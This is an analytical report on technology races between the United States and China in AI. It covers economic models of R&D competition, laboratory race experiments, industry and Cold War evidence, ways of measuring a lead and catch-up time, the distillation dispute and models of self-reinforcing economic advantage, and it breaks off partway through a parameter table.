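In this model, firms innovate partly to escape competition. Suppose that level rivals each earn a third of the industry's revenue as profit, and that a firm with a very large lead earns nearly all of it while its rival earns nearly nothing. Pulling ahead from a tie then raises profit by about two-thirds of the industry's revenue, but catching up raises it by only about one-third. When each innovation is very large, firms therefore try hardest when level and less hard when behind. The leader stops innovating altogether because it already earns almost the maximum, which is the strongest form of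 the replacement effect.

In this model, copying makes a lead less valuable because the lead won't last, but it also brings the firms level more often, which is when they work hardest. The next table applies the equations for very large innovations to the profits just described, with a discount rate of 5 percent and a research cost of 5 times the square of the hazard rate. The copying rate is the follower's hazard rate of catching up without any research of its own.

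| Copying rate per year | Each firm's hazard rate when level | Share of time level | Average years between advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 22% | 7.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 55% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 89% | 9.1 |

In most versions of their model, Aghion and colleagues found that some copying speeds up progress but a lot of it slows progress down. In the one-off contests of the previous section, a larger payoff for the loser always reduced effort. But copying can increase effort in a continuing race, because a follower that catches up becomes a threat again.

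A follower can also try harder as it falls further behind, instead of being discouraged. When each innovation is very small and customers see the two firms' products as somewhat different, Aghion and colleagues found that a follower's effort grows in proportion to the gap, so a firm four steps behind tries about four times as hard as a firm one step behind. This happens because a single success in their model closes any gap, which gives the firm furthest behind the most to gain. That assumption suits a technology that a follower can copy as a whole once it understands how it works, but not one that requires the follower to repeat every step the leader took, such as advanced chip manufacturing.

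Hörner (2004), in *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, modelled an endless race between two firms and found that competition is generally not fiercest when they are closest. A firm that is far enough ahead may invest heavily to put its lead beyond reach. A firm that is behind may invest to regain the lead, or to keep its rival from getting that far ahead. A leader's burst of spending may therefore be an attempt to end serious competition, and does not prove that its rival is close behind.

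Predictions for endless races are also sensitive to small changes in a model's parameters. In *Understanding perpetual R&D races*, Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) found that such changes determine whether the rivals should compete at all, and whether the competition should last or give way to one entrenched leader. Nobody can measure the costs and rewards of a race between states precisely enough to rely on such a prediction.

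### Visibility, luck and the finish line

Much of the disagreement between these models comes from three assumptions. One is that each rival can see the other's progress. Grossman and Shapiro assumed that rivals see it immediately, although they considered a delay more realistic. Fudenberg and colleagues studied a race with such a delay. In each period, a firm can advance one step at normal cost or two steps at more than double that cost, and it learns only afterwards what its rival did. A follower two or more steps behind quits, but a follower one step behind can sometimes catch up before the leader notices.

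Suppose the prize is 100, moving one step at normal speed costs 10, and sprinting two steps costs 30. The leader is one step from the end, and the follower is one step further back. If the follower were sure to quit, the leader would go at normal speed, and the follower could then sprint and tie. If the leader were sure to sprint, the follower would quit. Each side could exploit a predictable rival, so in equilibrium both choose at random. The leader goes at normal speed 60 percent of the time and sprints otherwise, while the follower quits 60 percent of the time and sprints otherwise. The follower wins 12 percent of these races, which on average exactly covers its costs.

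As the delay in seeing a rival's progress gets shorter, the gap that a follower can secretly close shrinks, until any lead at all ends the race. Better intelligence about a rival can therefore make competition less intense, by convincing the follower that it can't catch up unnoticed. A larger prize makes rivals that are closer together compete harder, but in this model it does not bring a follower two steps behind back into the race.

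Secrecy can also help a leader. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* that AI companies often keep their most capable systems private until release. In their model, a longer delay before release lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) study rivals whose private information keeps changing in *Preemption Games with Private Information*. Each side must guess how far the other has got when deciding when to move.

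Luck gives a follower a chance to catch up, and the follower can choose how much to rely on it. If both rivals use the same approach, which either works for both or fails for both, the follower stays behind either way. Suppose that approach has an 80 percent chance of working and an independent one has a 50 percent chance. The follower does better with the worse approach, because it catches up 10 percent of the time, when the leader's approach fails and its own succeeds. In *Two Ways to the Top*, a follower that is far enough behind switches to a riskier "crazy" technology that can put it ahead of the leader with a single success. Making this technology cheaper raises the follower's effort when the gap is large, but lowers effort when the gap is small, because falling behind does less harm and a big lead is less secure. A follower that cuts its spending on the leader's approach may therefore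 have switched approaches rather than given up.

The third assumption is that the race has a finish line. In such a race, a follower several steps behind may rationally stop, since nothing it learns will be useful after the leader has won. If the race has no finish line, staying close is valuable in itself, because it keeps the leader from getting out of reach and leaves the follower in a position to benefit from the next breakthrough. The United States and China may not agree on which kind of race they are in. A government that falls two breakthroughs behind has reason to quit or gamble if it believes that AGI would settle the contest, but reason to keep investing if it expects AI to keep improving long after that.

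## What experiments, industries and the Cold War show

In experiments where people compete in simulated races for money, they spend most when they are level with their rival, as most of the models predict, but those who fall slightly behind usually keep competing. Firms seem to react to each other less than the models imply. During the Cold War, the United States sped up its weapons programmes when it believed it was behind.

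### Races in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the prize, show each player exactly where the rival stands and record every unit spent. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, had 108 students at Chapman University in California play a best-of-three race. Each student ran 20 races against randomly chosen opponents and could spend between 0 and 100 in every round. For a third of them, the rules matched the earlier worked example exactly, with a prize of 100 for the race and nothing for winning a single round:

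| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the first round, each | 16.4 | 22.2 |
| Leader's spending in the second round | 14.1 | 28.5 |
| Follower's spending in the second round | 4.7 | 23.5 |
| Spending in the deciding round, each | 25 | about 32 |
| Leader's chance of winning the second round | 75% | 61% |

The leader outspent the follower, and spending peaked in the deciding round, as the theory predicts. But losing the first round barely discouraged the students. Followers spent five times the predicted amount, and slightly more than they had spent when the score was level. In theory, a player who loses the first round has a one in eight chance of winning the prize, but with the students' actual spending the chance was about one in five.

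Because of this persistence, the students lost an average of 11 per race, whereas in equilibrium each would have gained 18. They spent less as they gained experience, but in the last five races they still spent far more than predicted.

Mago and colleagues discuss several explanations. Players make mistakes, and they may keep spending because they have already spent a lot, since those who spent more in the first two rounds also spent more in the third. Some simply like winning. In an earlier experiment by Sheremeta, about half of the participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing. Players may also care more about beating the opponent than about earning money. A player who cares only about the gap between their earnings and the opponent's has a rivalry coefficient of 1, which doubles the stake and therefore the spending. This would raise the predicted total from 32 per student to 64,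 close to the actual 61. But it doesn't explain why followers persisted, because the leader would still spend three times as much as the follower if both stakes doubled.

A liking for winning individual rounds explains more. Mago and colleagues paid another group of students 25 for each round they won. In theory, this prize raises the follower's spending in the second round from 4.7 to 13.2 and the leader's from 14.1 to 22.0. The follower's spending rises proportionally more because it now gains from winning the round even if it loses the race. Students who enjoy winning a round may behave as if such a prize existed. States can have the same motive. The Soviet Union won great prestige with the first satellite and the first person in orbit, although it never landed anyone on the Moon. A follower is more likely to stay in a race if the milestones bring their own rewards.

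The last group played a version in which luck mattered more. A player who spent twice as much as the opponent won 57 percent of rounds, compared with 67 percent under the other rules. The theory predicts that both players spend the same in the second round of this version, so any extra spending by first-round winners would probably have come from confidence. The winners spent 24.4 and the losers 23.3, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The leader's extra effort in the other groups therefore probably came from incentives rather than confidence.

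A best-of-three race can't show what happens when a follower is several steps behind. Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested this with 94 people in Montreal, who ran 470 races to a finish line at 16 points for a prize of 20. On each turn a player could stand still at no cost, advance one point for 0.2, or sprint two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each received an extra point, which represented knowledge gained from the other's research. As in the two-speed race that Fudenberg and colleagues analysed, a follower two or more points behind should quit, and the leader should then proceed at the cheaper speed. The followers did this instead:

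| Points behind | Sprinted | Advanced one point | Stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| 3 | 47% | 21% | 33% |
| 4 | 31% | 16% | 53% |

(The middle row adds up to 101 percent because of rounding.)

Followers who were five or more points behind stood still 94 percent of the time on average. So people do give up, but most do so only at about twice the gap that the theory predicts. Persisting seldom won them the race, because players who started two or four points ahead won about 95 percent of the time. It also wasted money. Players in these unequal races lost between 6 and 20 percent of what they could have earned together, while the theory predicts no loss. In races that started level, players wasted less than predicted. They lost 27 percent in the longer ones rather than the predicted 38, which Kassab and Xie attribute to races becoming unequal along the way and so less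 intense.

Average effort was highest among tied players, lower among leaders and lowest among followers. Players also invested more after a turn in which both had received the extra point. Kassab and Xie conclude that gaining knowledge from a rival encourages investment. But players received that point only if both had just invested, so the pattern may partly reflect people who invest on every turn.

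Daniel Zizzo (2002) found much less support for the theory when he tested Harris and Vickers's model, in which the leader makes more effort than the follower and both try harder as the gap narrows. In his experiment, the first player to win ten rounds won the race. Leaders didn't invest more than followers unless the followers were far behind, and for the most part the gap didn't affect investment as predicted. Players who were level invested more near the finish, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so this may have had nothing to do with the rival. Zizzo's players also had limited budgets, which, as Mago and colleagues point out, makes it hard to tell whether they were reacting to the opponent or trying to make their money last.

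Breitmoser and colleagues tested races without a finish line. The players were far less sensitive to small changes in costs and rewards than the theory predicts. They invested most when they were close together, and in most versions of the game one side tended to gain an entrenched lead. Kassab and Xie note that a model in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, fits these results well. Forecasters might therefore worry more about the theory's assumption that nobody makes mistakes than about how sensitive its predictions are to small changes.

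In 2018, Aghion, Bechtold, Cassar and Herz published an experiment on step-by-step innovation, based on the same theory as the endless race in Aghion and colleagues' earlier model. They made competition harsher by reducing what two players earned when they were level. As Kassab and Xie report, level players then invested more and followers invested less. Both reactions fit the theory, because harsher competition gives a level player more reason to escape and a follower less reason to catch up. The experimenters changed the reward themselves, so the result is good evidence of cause and effect. But it applies to players who know exactly how much they will earn in each position, and governments don't know this.

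### Firms and scientists

Drug companies should be a good place to find patent races, since a patent on a successful medicine is extremely valuable. In *Racing to Invest?*, published in 1994, Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson examined research spending at ten large pharmaceutical firms, programme by programme. After accounting for scientific advances that made a field more promising for everyone, they found that one firm's investment was only weakly related to its rivals' investment in the same field. A firm's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals' research succeeded, as one would expect if knowledge spreads between firms.

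This is evidence against simple racing, in which each firm spends more because the others do. It is weaker evidence against the models described here, because a rational firm's response depends on its position. In the lottery contest for a prize of 100, a firm should raise its spending from 16 to 25 if its rival raises its own from 4 to 25, then cut back to 16 if the rival increases to 64. The average response across firms in both situations could be close to zero even if every firm was responding to its rivals.

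Josh Lerner's 1997 article *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* followed makers of computer disk drives from 1971 to 1988. Firms that trailed the leader were the most likely to innovate, the opposite of what the discouragement effect predicts. One explanation is the replacement effect, in which a leader's new drive takes sales from its existing one. Another is that followers find it easier to improve because the leader has already shown what is possible. Only the first is a response to incentives, and the two are hard to tell apart using sales records. Lerner also observed firms' products rather than their effort, and a firm can spend heavily for years without producing a better drive.

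IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020) describes research on what happened after two firms raced to patent the same discovery and only one obtained the patent. Winners did 14 percent more follow-up innovation. Losers were almost three times as likely to abandon the invention, and those that continued had to design around the winner's patent.

The losing firms gave up partly because patent law blocked them, which it can't do to a rival state. The method also finds only races in which both firms kept going until they could file for a patent, so it can't measure how many followers dropped out earlier. In fields where races were common, firms obtained 53 percent more patents and tended to patent in smaller steps. Racing may have caused this, but promising fields would attract more rivals and more patents anyway.

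*Race to the Bottom*, by Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, studies scientists who race to publish the structure of a protein. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures, records objective measures of their quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved the molecule. Hill and Stein found that scientists competed most over the proteins that looked most important in advance, and that they finished those structures faster and at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among research groups whose funding did not depend on publishing first, which suggests that rushing was a large part of the cause, rather than important proteins just being harder to work on. Models that consider only how much rivals spend leave out this choice to take less time over each project.

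A companion paper, *Scooped!*, compared teams that had worked on the same protein at the same time. The team that published second still received about 45 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so this race was far from winner-takes-all. Scientists surveyed for the paper expected a larger penalty for coming second. People can therefore overestimate the stakes of a race even in a profession where they see the results of many, whereas governments see very few.

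### The United States and the Soviet Union

Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) examined how the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop new weapons. American programmes sped up when the US government thought it was falling behind or losing its lead, and slowed when it was quickly pulling ahead.

Most of this pattern fits the theory, which predicts that a leader will try harder when its rival is catching up. Several models also predict that a leader with a comfortable margin will ease off. The exception is speeding up from behind. A follower has reason to do so if it fears defeat more than its rival does, if the race has no finish line, or if the gap is small. The small gap was probably decisive here, since the United States was much richer and had little reason to think that catching up was hopeless. Kassab and Xie's players also sprinted when they were two points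 behind. Koubi's evidence shows how a strong state reacts to a setback, but it can't show how large a gap would make one quit.

Washington sometimes reacted to a gap that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many American officials and politicians came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. In the models, a rival responds to its actual position in the race, which a real government can only estimate.

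Many political scientists explain military spending by what happens inside a government. The armed services, weapons laboratories and contractors want their programmes to grow, and officials usually start each budget from the previous one. Koubi's finding that American programmes slowed when the country was far ahead is evidence against the view that only these factors matter.

Koubi's evidence is weaker against a milder version of the internal-politics explanation, in which agencies that want money have reason to report that the country is falling behind. In 1961, Air Force intelligence gave a much higher estimate of Soviet intercontinental missiles than Army or Navy intelligence did, and the Air Force would operate most of the new American ones. If ambitious agencies push up both the estimates and the budget, programmes will speed up whenever officials believe the country is behind, even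 if the rival has done nothing. The United States also deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967, years after it had learned that it was ahead. Koubi studied the development of new technology, not the number of weapons built, so internal politics may explain the size of the arsenal better than it explains the pace of invention.

The Soviet Union is the better test of discouragement, because it was usually the follower and had a much smaller economy. After the Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, it turned to space stations, and in 1974 it gave up its own Moon rocket. It was also far behind in missiles in the early 1960s, but it kept building them, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. Both outcomes fit the models, because only the Moon race had a finish line. But these are only two cases, and the Soviet Union would have had a good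 reason to abandon its Moon rocket even without a rival, since all four test launches had failed.

When a government spends more on research, private firms may do the same, or they may cut back because the state is now paying. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, using data on industries in the developed countries of the OECD and on firms in France. To isolate the effect of public money, they focused on changes in defence research spending, which depend more on military priorities than on an industry's commercial prospects. When public funding of research rose by 10 percent, private funding rose by about 5 percent.

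A defence budget can therefore understate how much a state has accelerated. Moretti and colleagues also found signs that public research in one country raises private research in the same industry abroad, so a government may also stimulate its competitors. Most of the countries they studied were allies with open trade, and the effect on a hostile state could be much smaller. The 5 percent figure may also not apply to AI, where private companies supply most of the investment.

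### From students to governments

Students in these experiments usually play the same race many times, and with practice their behaviour moves closer to what the theory predicts. Governments rarely run the same race twice, so they may behave more like students in their first few attempts, when spending is highest. But governments also have analysts and treasuries to restrain them, and far more at stake than a student who earns about 20 dollars.

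Averages are also less useful when there are only two players. Among the students who received nothing for winning a round, the most cautious spent 11 per race and the most aggressive spent 128, more than the prize was worth. A theory that described the average student perfectly would still have been badly wrong about both, and a race between two states might involve two leaders just as unusual.

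China is usually considered the follower in AI, while the best evidence on how a state adjusts its effort comes from the United States. If Koubi's pattern still holds, the United States will speed up as its lead shrinks or appears to shrink. For China, the nearest parallels are the Soviet missile programme and the laboratory players who kept competing hard when two points behind. Both suggest that a small American lead would not make China give up. A large lead might, but none of these studies indicates how large it would have to be, and points in a laboratory game can't be converted into months of AI progress.

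## Measuring a lead and how quickly it is lost

If the leader in a race stops, a rival six months behind may need a full year to catch up, or less than five months, depending on how the rival makes its progress. The usual estimates of the American lead over China in AI don't account for this.

### Three meanings of "months ahead"

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, separates three measures of a lead:

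- The *capability gap* is the distance between the two rivals' technology today, in points on some scale.
- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader was where the follower is now.
- The *catch-up time* is how long the leader could stand still and remain ahead.

Suppose the leader is at 100 points, the follower is at 94, and both gain one point a month. The capability gap is 6 points and the calendar lag is six months. If both speed up to two points a month, the lag falls to three months, although the gap stays at 6 points. Neither number gives the catch-up time, which depends on how fast the follower would advance if the leader stopped.

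### Why the same lag gives different answers

In Gan's model, a follower advances through its own research and through diffusion from the leader. If the gap is G, the follower's progress per month is

a + δG,

where a is the contribution of its own research and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower that has drawn level has nothing left to copy, so diffusion stops.

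Take a follower that is 6 points behind and gains one point a month, 0.2 from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower slows down as it approaches:

| Months since the leader stopped | Gap | Follower's gain per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

In general, the catch-up time is ln(1 + δG/a)/δ, which here gives 12 months. A follower that gained the same one point a month entirely from its own research would not slow down, so it would catch up in six months.

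Gan's full model adds two features. Research speeds up as AI improves, and computing power, or "compute", doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. These are the results for a follower with a calendar lag of six months:

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research capacity (leader = 1) | Catch-up time in months |
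|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 |

The last row describes a follower that has as much compute as the leader but learns nothing from the leader. It needs less than six months to repeat the leader's last six months of progress because it has more compute than the leader had then. Six months ago, the leader's research capacity was 0.71 of what it is now. A follower with a capacity of 0.71 today therefore takes six months to repeat that progress, and a follower with the leader's present capacity takes 4.4 months.

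The catch-up time can also shrink while the gap stays the same. Gan calculates that if both rivals stop developing AI but keep adding compute, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

A leader that slows down without stopping may keep its lead. In the simple example, a leader that continues at 0.5 points a month stays ahead indefinitely, because the follower's own research adds only 0.2. But the gap shrinks towards 2.25 points, and the catch-up time falls to about seven months. If the leader slows to 0.1 points a month, the follower overtakes it after about 16 months.

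Gan's calibration assumes a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then calculated that 81 percent diffusion would make the two figures consistent. In a simpler version with constant research speeds, a lag of four months would imply 94 percent and a lag of eight months 58 percent. Nobody has measured the diffusion share directly, yet it can make the difference between a catch-up time of 12 months and one of six.

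### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates in months are calendar lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models get right and wrong. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

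DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, which are harder for a developer to train a model on.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity alone, it matched an American model from February, a lag of four months. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14.

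The writer Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, and wrote that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. He gives both numbers as background, not as measurements. Späth's figures for the two countries' shares of world computing capacity imply a ratio of about five to one.

Other estimates measure the lead as a gap in capability. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to the ChinaTechNews.com article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

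Small percentages like these can be misleading, because two models that score close to the maximum on a test cannot be far apart on it. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 scored 99 and 96 percent on one set of mathematics problems, but 78 and 44 percent on a private programming test. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5 has about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

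The choice of test mattered even more for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in a ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes did not say how many months behind Kimi K3 was. A government that worries about cyberattacks should probably give the simulated attack more weight than the coding ranking.

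A shrinking lag in months also doesn't prove that the follower is closing the gap in capability. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best *open-weight models*, whose parameters anyone can download, have been four months and 8 index points behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The leading models therefore probably improved faster than that trend in 2026, which shortens the lag in months for any given gap in points.

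All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep their best systems private for longer than Chinese companies do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

None of these estimates measures how long China would take to catch up if the United States stopped, which nobody can observe while the United States keeps going. The compute ratio helps in estimating that time because it affects how fast China could advance alone. In Gan's model, a country with one-seventh of the leader's compute does research at about 0.38 of the leader's speed. His main calibration uses a speed of 0.13, which corresponds to a 58-fold compute disadvantage. With the sevenfold ratio, China would catch a halted leader in about eight months instead of 12, if the lag is six months and both countries use their compute equally well. Chinese laboratories may use theirs less well, or have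 to devote more of it to serving customers, and catching up would then take longer.

### How knowledge reaches the follower

Publication is the most open channel. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and companies everywhere built on it. Published ideas now flow in both directions, since China produces 41 percent of top AI papers, according to the Stanford report. Releasing a product can also reveal that a method works, as OpenAI's o1 did.

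Releasing a model's weights transfers more than publishing a paper does, because the recipient gets a working system. This channel may now help the United States at least as much as China. CAISI judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, and American companies can download it.

In *distillation*, a developer asks a stronger model difficult questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from o1. The researchers had another OpenAI model translate them and used the resulting 10,750 training examples, in two languages, to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer pays for each answer once and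 can reuse it indefinitely, which is valuable in a country short of chips.

Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and it doesn't remove the need for compute. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. Distillation fits the diffusion term in Gan's equation well, since a student model has less to gain as it approaches its teacher.

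Hiring can move knowledge that nobody has written down. Wang reports that higher salaries and better access to compute draw many Chinese researchers to American laboratories, so hiring currently helps the leader keep its position. This effect could reverse if those researchers went home.

Theft can transfer a finished model in one step, whereas in Gan's equation the gap closes gradually. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which China steals both research secrets and finished models but stays three to six months behind through 2028 because it lacks compute. This is a forecast, not evidence, but it has a historical parallel. The first Soviet atomic bomb copied an American design obtained by spies, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium. It tested the bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

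### The dispute over distillation

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) from these models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They accept that distillation is legitimate in itself, but object to companies using it to copy restricted capabilities in breach of the American companies' terms. They consider it the core of the six companies' strategy.

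China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral practice that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also object that the agencies provided no evidence.

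Part of the agencies' account can't be right as written. They say DeepSeek distilled American models for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, so the agencies may be wrong about the dates but right that distillation took place.

The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

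This is partly a dispute about the diffusion share in Gan's model. If the American official is right, Chinese progress would slow sharply without new American models to learn from, and the United States could stop for longer without losing its lead. If Chinese developers rely more on their own work, the same lag in months would protect the United States less. Gan estimates that halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, so even a very successful campaign against distillation and other leaks would gain the leader only about three months.

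### When the leader's skill becomes a handicap

Diffusion can bring a follower level with the leader, but in Gan's model it can't put the follower ahead. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) proposed an explanation for how one country overtakes another. In their model, countries become more productive with experience, which normally keeps the leader ahead. A new technology can let a follower overtake if it is less productive at first than the old one is for experienced users.

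Suppose a new technology arrives that neither country has used:

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Wage per worker | 10 | 5 |
| Output per worker, old technology | 10 | 4 |
| Output per worker, new technology | 8 | 8 |
| Cost per unit, old technology | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Cost per unit, new technology | 1.25 | 0.63 |

The leader's firms keep the old technology because switching would raise their costs, while the follower's firms switch and can undercut the leader's firms. If experience eventually raises output with the new technology to 20 per worker, the follower becomes the more productive country, and its wages can rise above the leader's.

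Lower wages would not lead the leader's firms to switch to the new technology, because it would still produce 8 per worker and the old one 10. A firm might accept early losses if it expected to earn them back later. But Brezis and colleagues assume that experience spreads to every firm in the country, so a firm that invested would also be training its domestic competitors. The country therefore loses its lead even though each firm's decision is sensible. This differs from the replacement effect, in which an incumbent innovates less to protect its existing profits.

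In this model, one country overtakes another only if the wage difference between them is large and the new technology looks unattractive to experienced producers at first but is much better in the end. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use with the new one.

This last condition makes it harder to argue that China will leapfrog the United States in AI. A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies more reason to develop methods that need less compute, but if those methods succeed, American laboratories can probably adopt them and run them on far more chips. Wang describes some Chinese researchers who believe that progress will come to depend on combining AI with robots. The condition would then be easier to meet, because experience with chatbots may not help much in building machines. A government can also pay for the unprofitable early years of a new technology, which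 a single firm would not do.

### Invention and adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, rather than by inventing them first or dominating a new industry. He thinks the most important factor is whether a country trains enough ordinary engineers to put a technology to use in many industries.

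Ding's account of the late nineteenth century is an example. The United States became the leading economy, even though Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. A theory based on dominating new industries would favour Germany as Britain's successor. Ding attributes the American lead to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts from one American industry to another, helped by engineering schools and common standards. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that output per person in the United States in 1913 was about 8 percent higher than in Britain and 45 percent higher than in Germany.

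America's overtaking of Britain fits Brezis and colleagues' model poorly in one respect. In the model the challenger wins through low wages, but American workers earned more than British ones. Because labour was scarce and expensive, American firms had a reason to buy machines.

One objection to Ding is that wide adoption may have been partly a result of American advantages rather than their cause. The United States had abundant land and coal and a huge domestic market, all of which made mass production profitable. With only a few industrial revolutions to compare, historians can't easily separate cause from result.

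Another objection is that economic size is not the only kind of power. German chemists were the first to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air on an industrial scale. This let Germany keep making explosives during the First World War after the British blockade cut off its nitrate imports. Germany lost the war, but without that invention it might have run out of ammunition years earlier.

Chinese policy is close to Ding's advice. Kyle Chan stated in written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, education and government, and are not aiming for AGI. If Ding is right, the gap in months between American and Chinese models is a poor guide to which country will gain more from AI, and governments should compare how widely factories, hospitals and armies use it. But his evidence comes from technologies that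 took decades to spread and could not improve themselves. If AI does a growing share of the research that produces better AI, being first could matter far more than it did for machine tools.

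## When a lead grows by itself

A technological lead grows by itself when being ahead speeds up the leader by more than copying speeds up the follower. AI might meet this condition because better AI helps with research on still better AI, because customers supply data that improves it, or because its profits pay for more data centres. Economists can define exactly how strong these effects would have to be for a lead to grow, but they have barely begun to measure them.

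### Three kinds of advantage

A *first-mover advantage* is an initial lead that lasts for a limited time, such as the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which ended with the Soviet test of 1949.

Philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination."

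In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) is more concerned with whether a lead is growing or shrinking. A *decisive economic advantage* is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore balance in any relevant time. A country that is 50 percent richer than its rival, but whose lead halves every four years, will be only 1.6 percent richer after 20 years. A country that starts 5 percent richer, and whose lead doubles every four years, will be 160 percent richer. Only the second country might have a decisive economic advantage.

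Such a lead doesn't necessarily bring military control, because a much poorer country with nuclear weapons may still be able to deter a rich one. A state might also gain military control without such a lead, through a single new weapon. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would turn into political dominance.

### The three gaps

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

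- X is the gap in technology, meaning how much each worker, human or AI, produces.
- Z is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy wants to put to work.
- H is the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity available to run AI.

The gaps are natural logarithms of ratios. A gap of zero means the rivals are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. If an AI worker does as much as a person, a country with one AI worker per person has an effective workforce of 2 per person, and a country with three has 4. The deployment gap between them is 0.69.

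The income gap Y depends on the other gaps. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is ample, Y = X + Z, so a leader with 1.5 times the technology and twice the deployment has three times the follower's income. If investment adjusts slowly, the same leader starts at about 2.2 times and approaches three times as it builds more factories and machines.

Each gap changes over time according to its own equation:

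- yearly change in X = head start + λx·X + β·(the smaller of Z and H)
- yearly change in Z = head start + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·(Z − H, if positive)
- yearly change in H = head start + μ·Y + λh·H

The head starts are temporary advantages, such as better laboratories or easier regulation, that fade after a period of three months to two years. The other terms continue indefinitely:

| Symbol | What it measures | Range simulated |
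|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap closes through diffusion (negative) or feeds itself because AI improves AI (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
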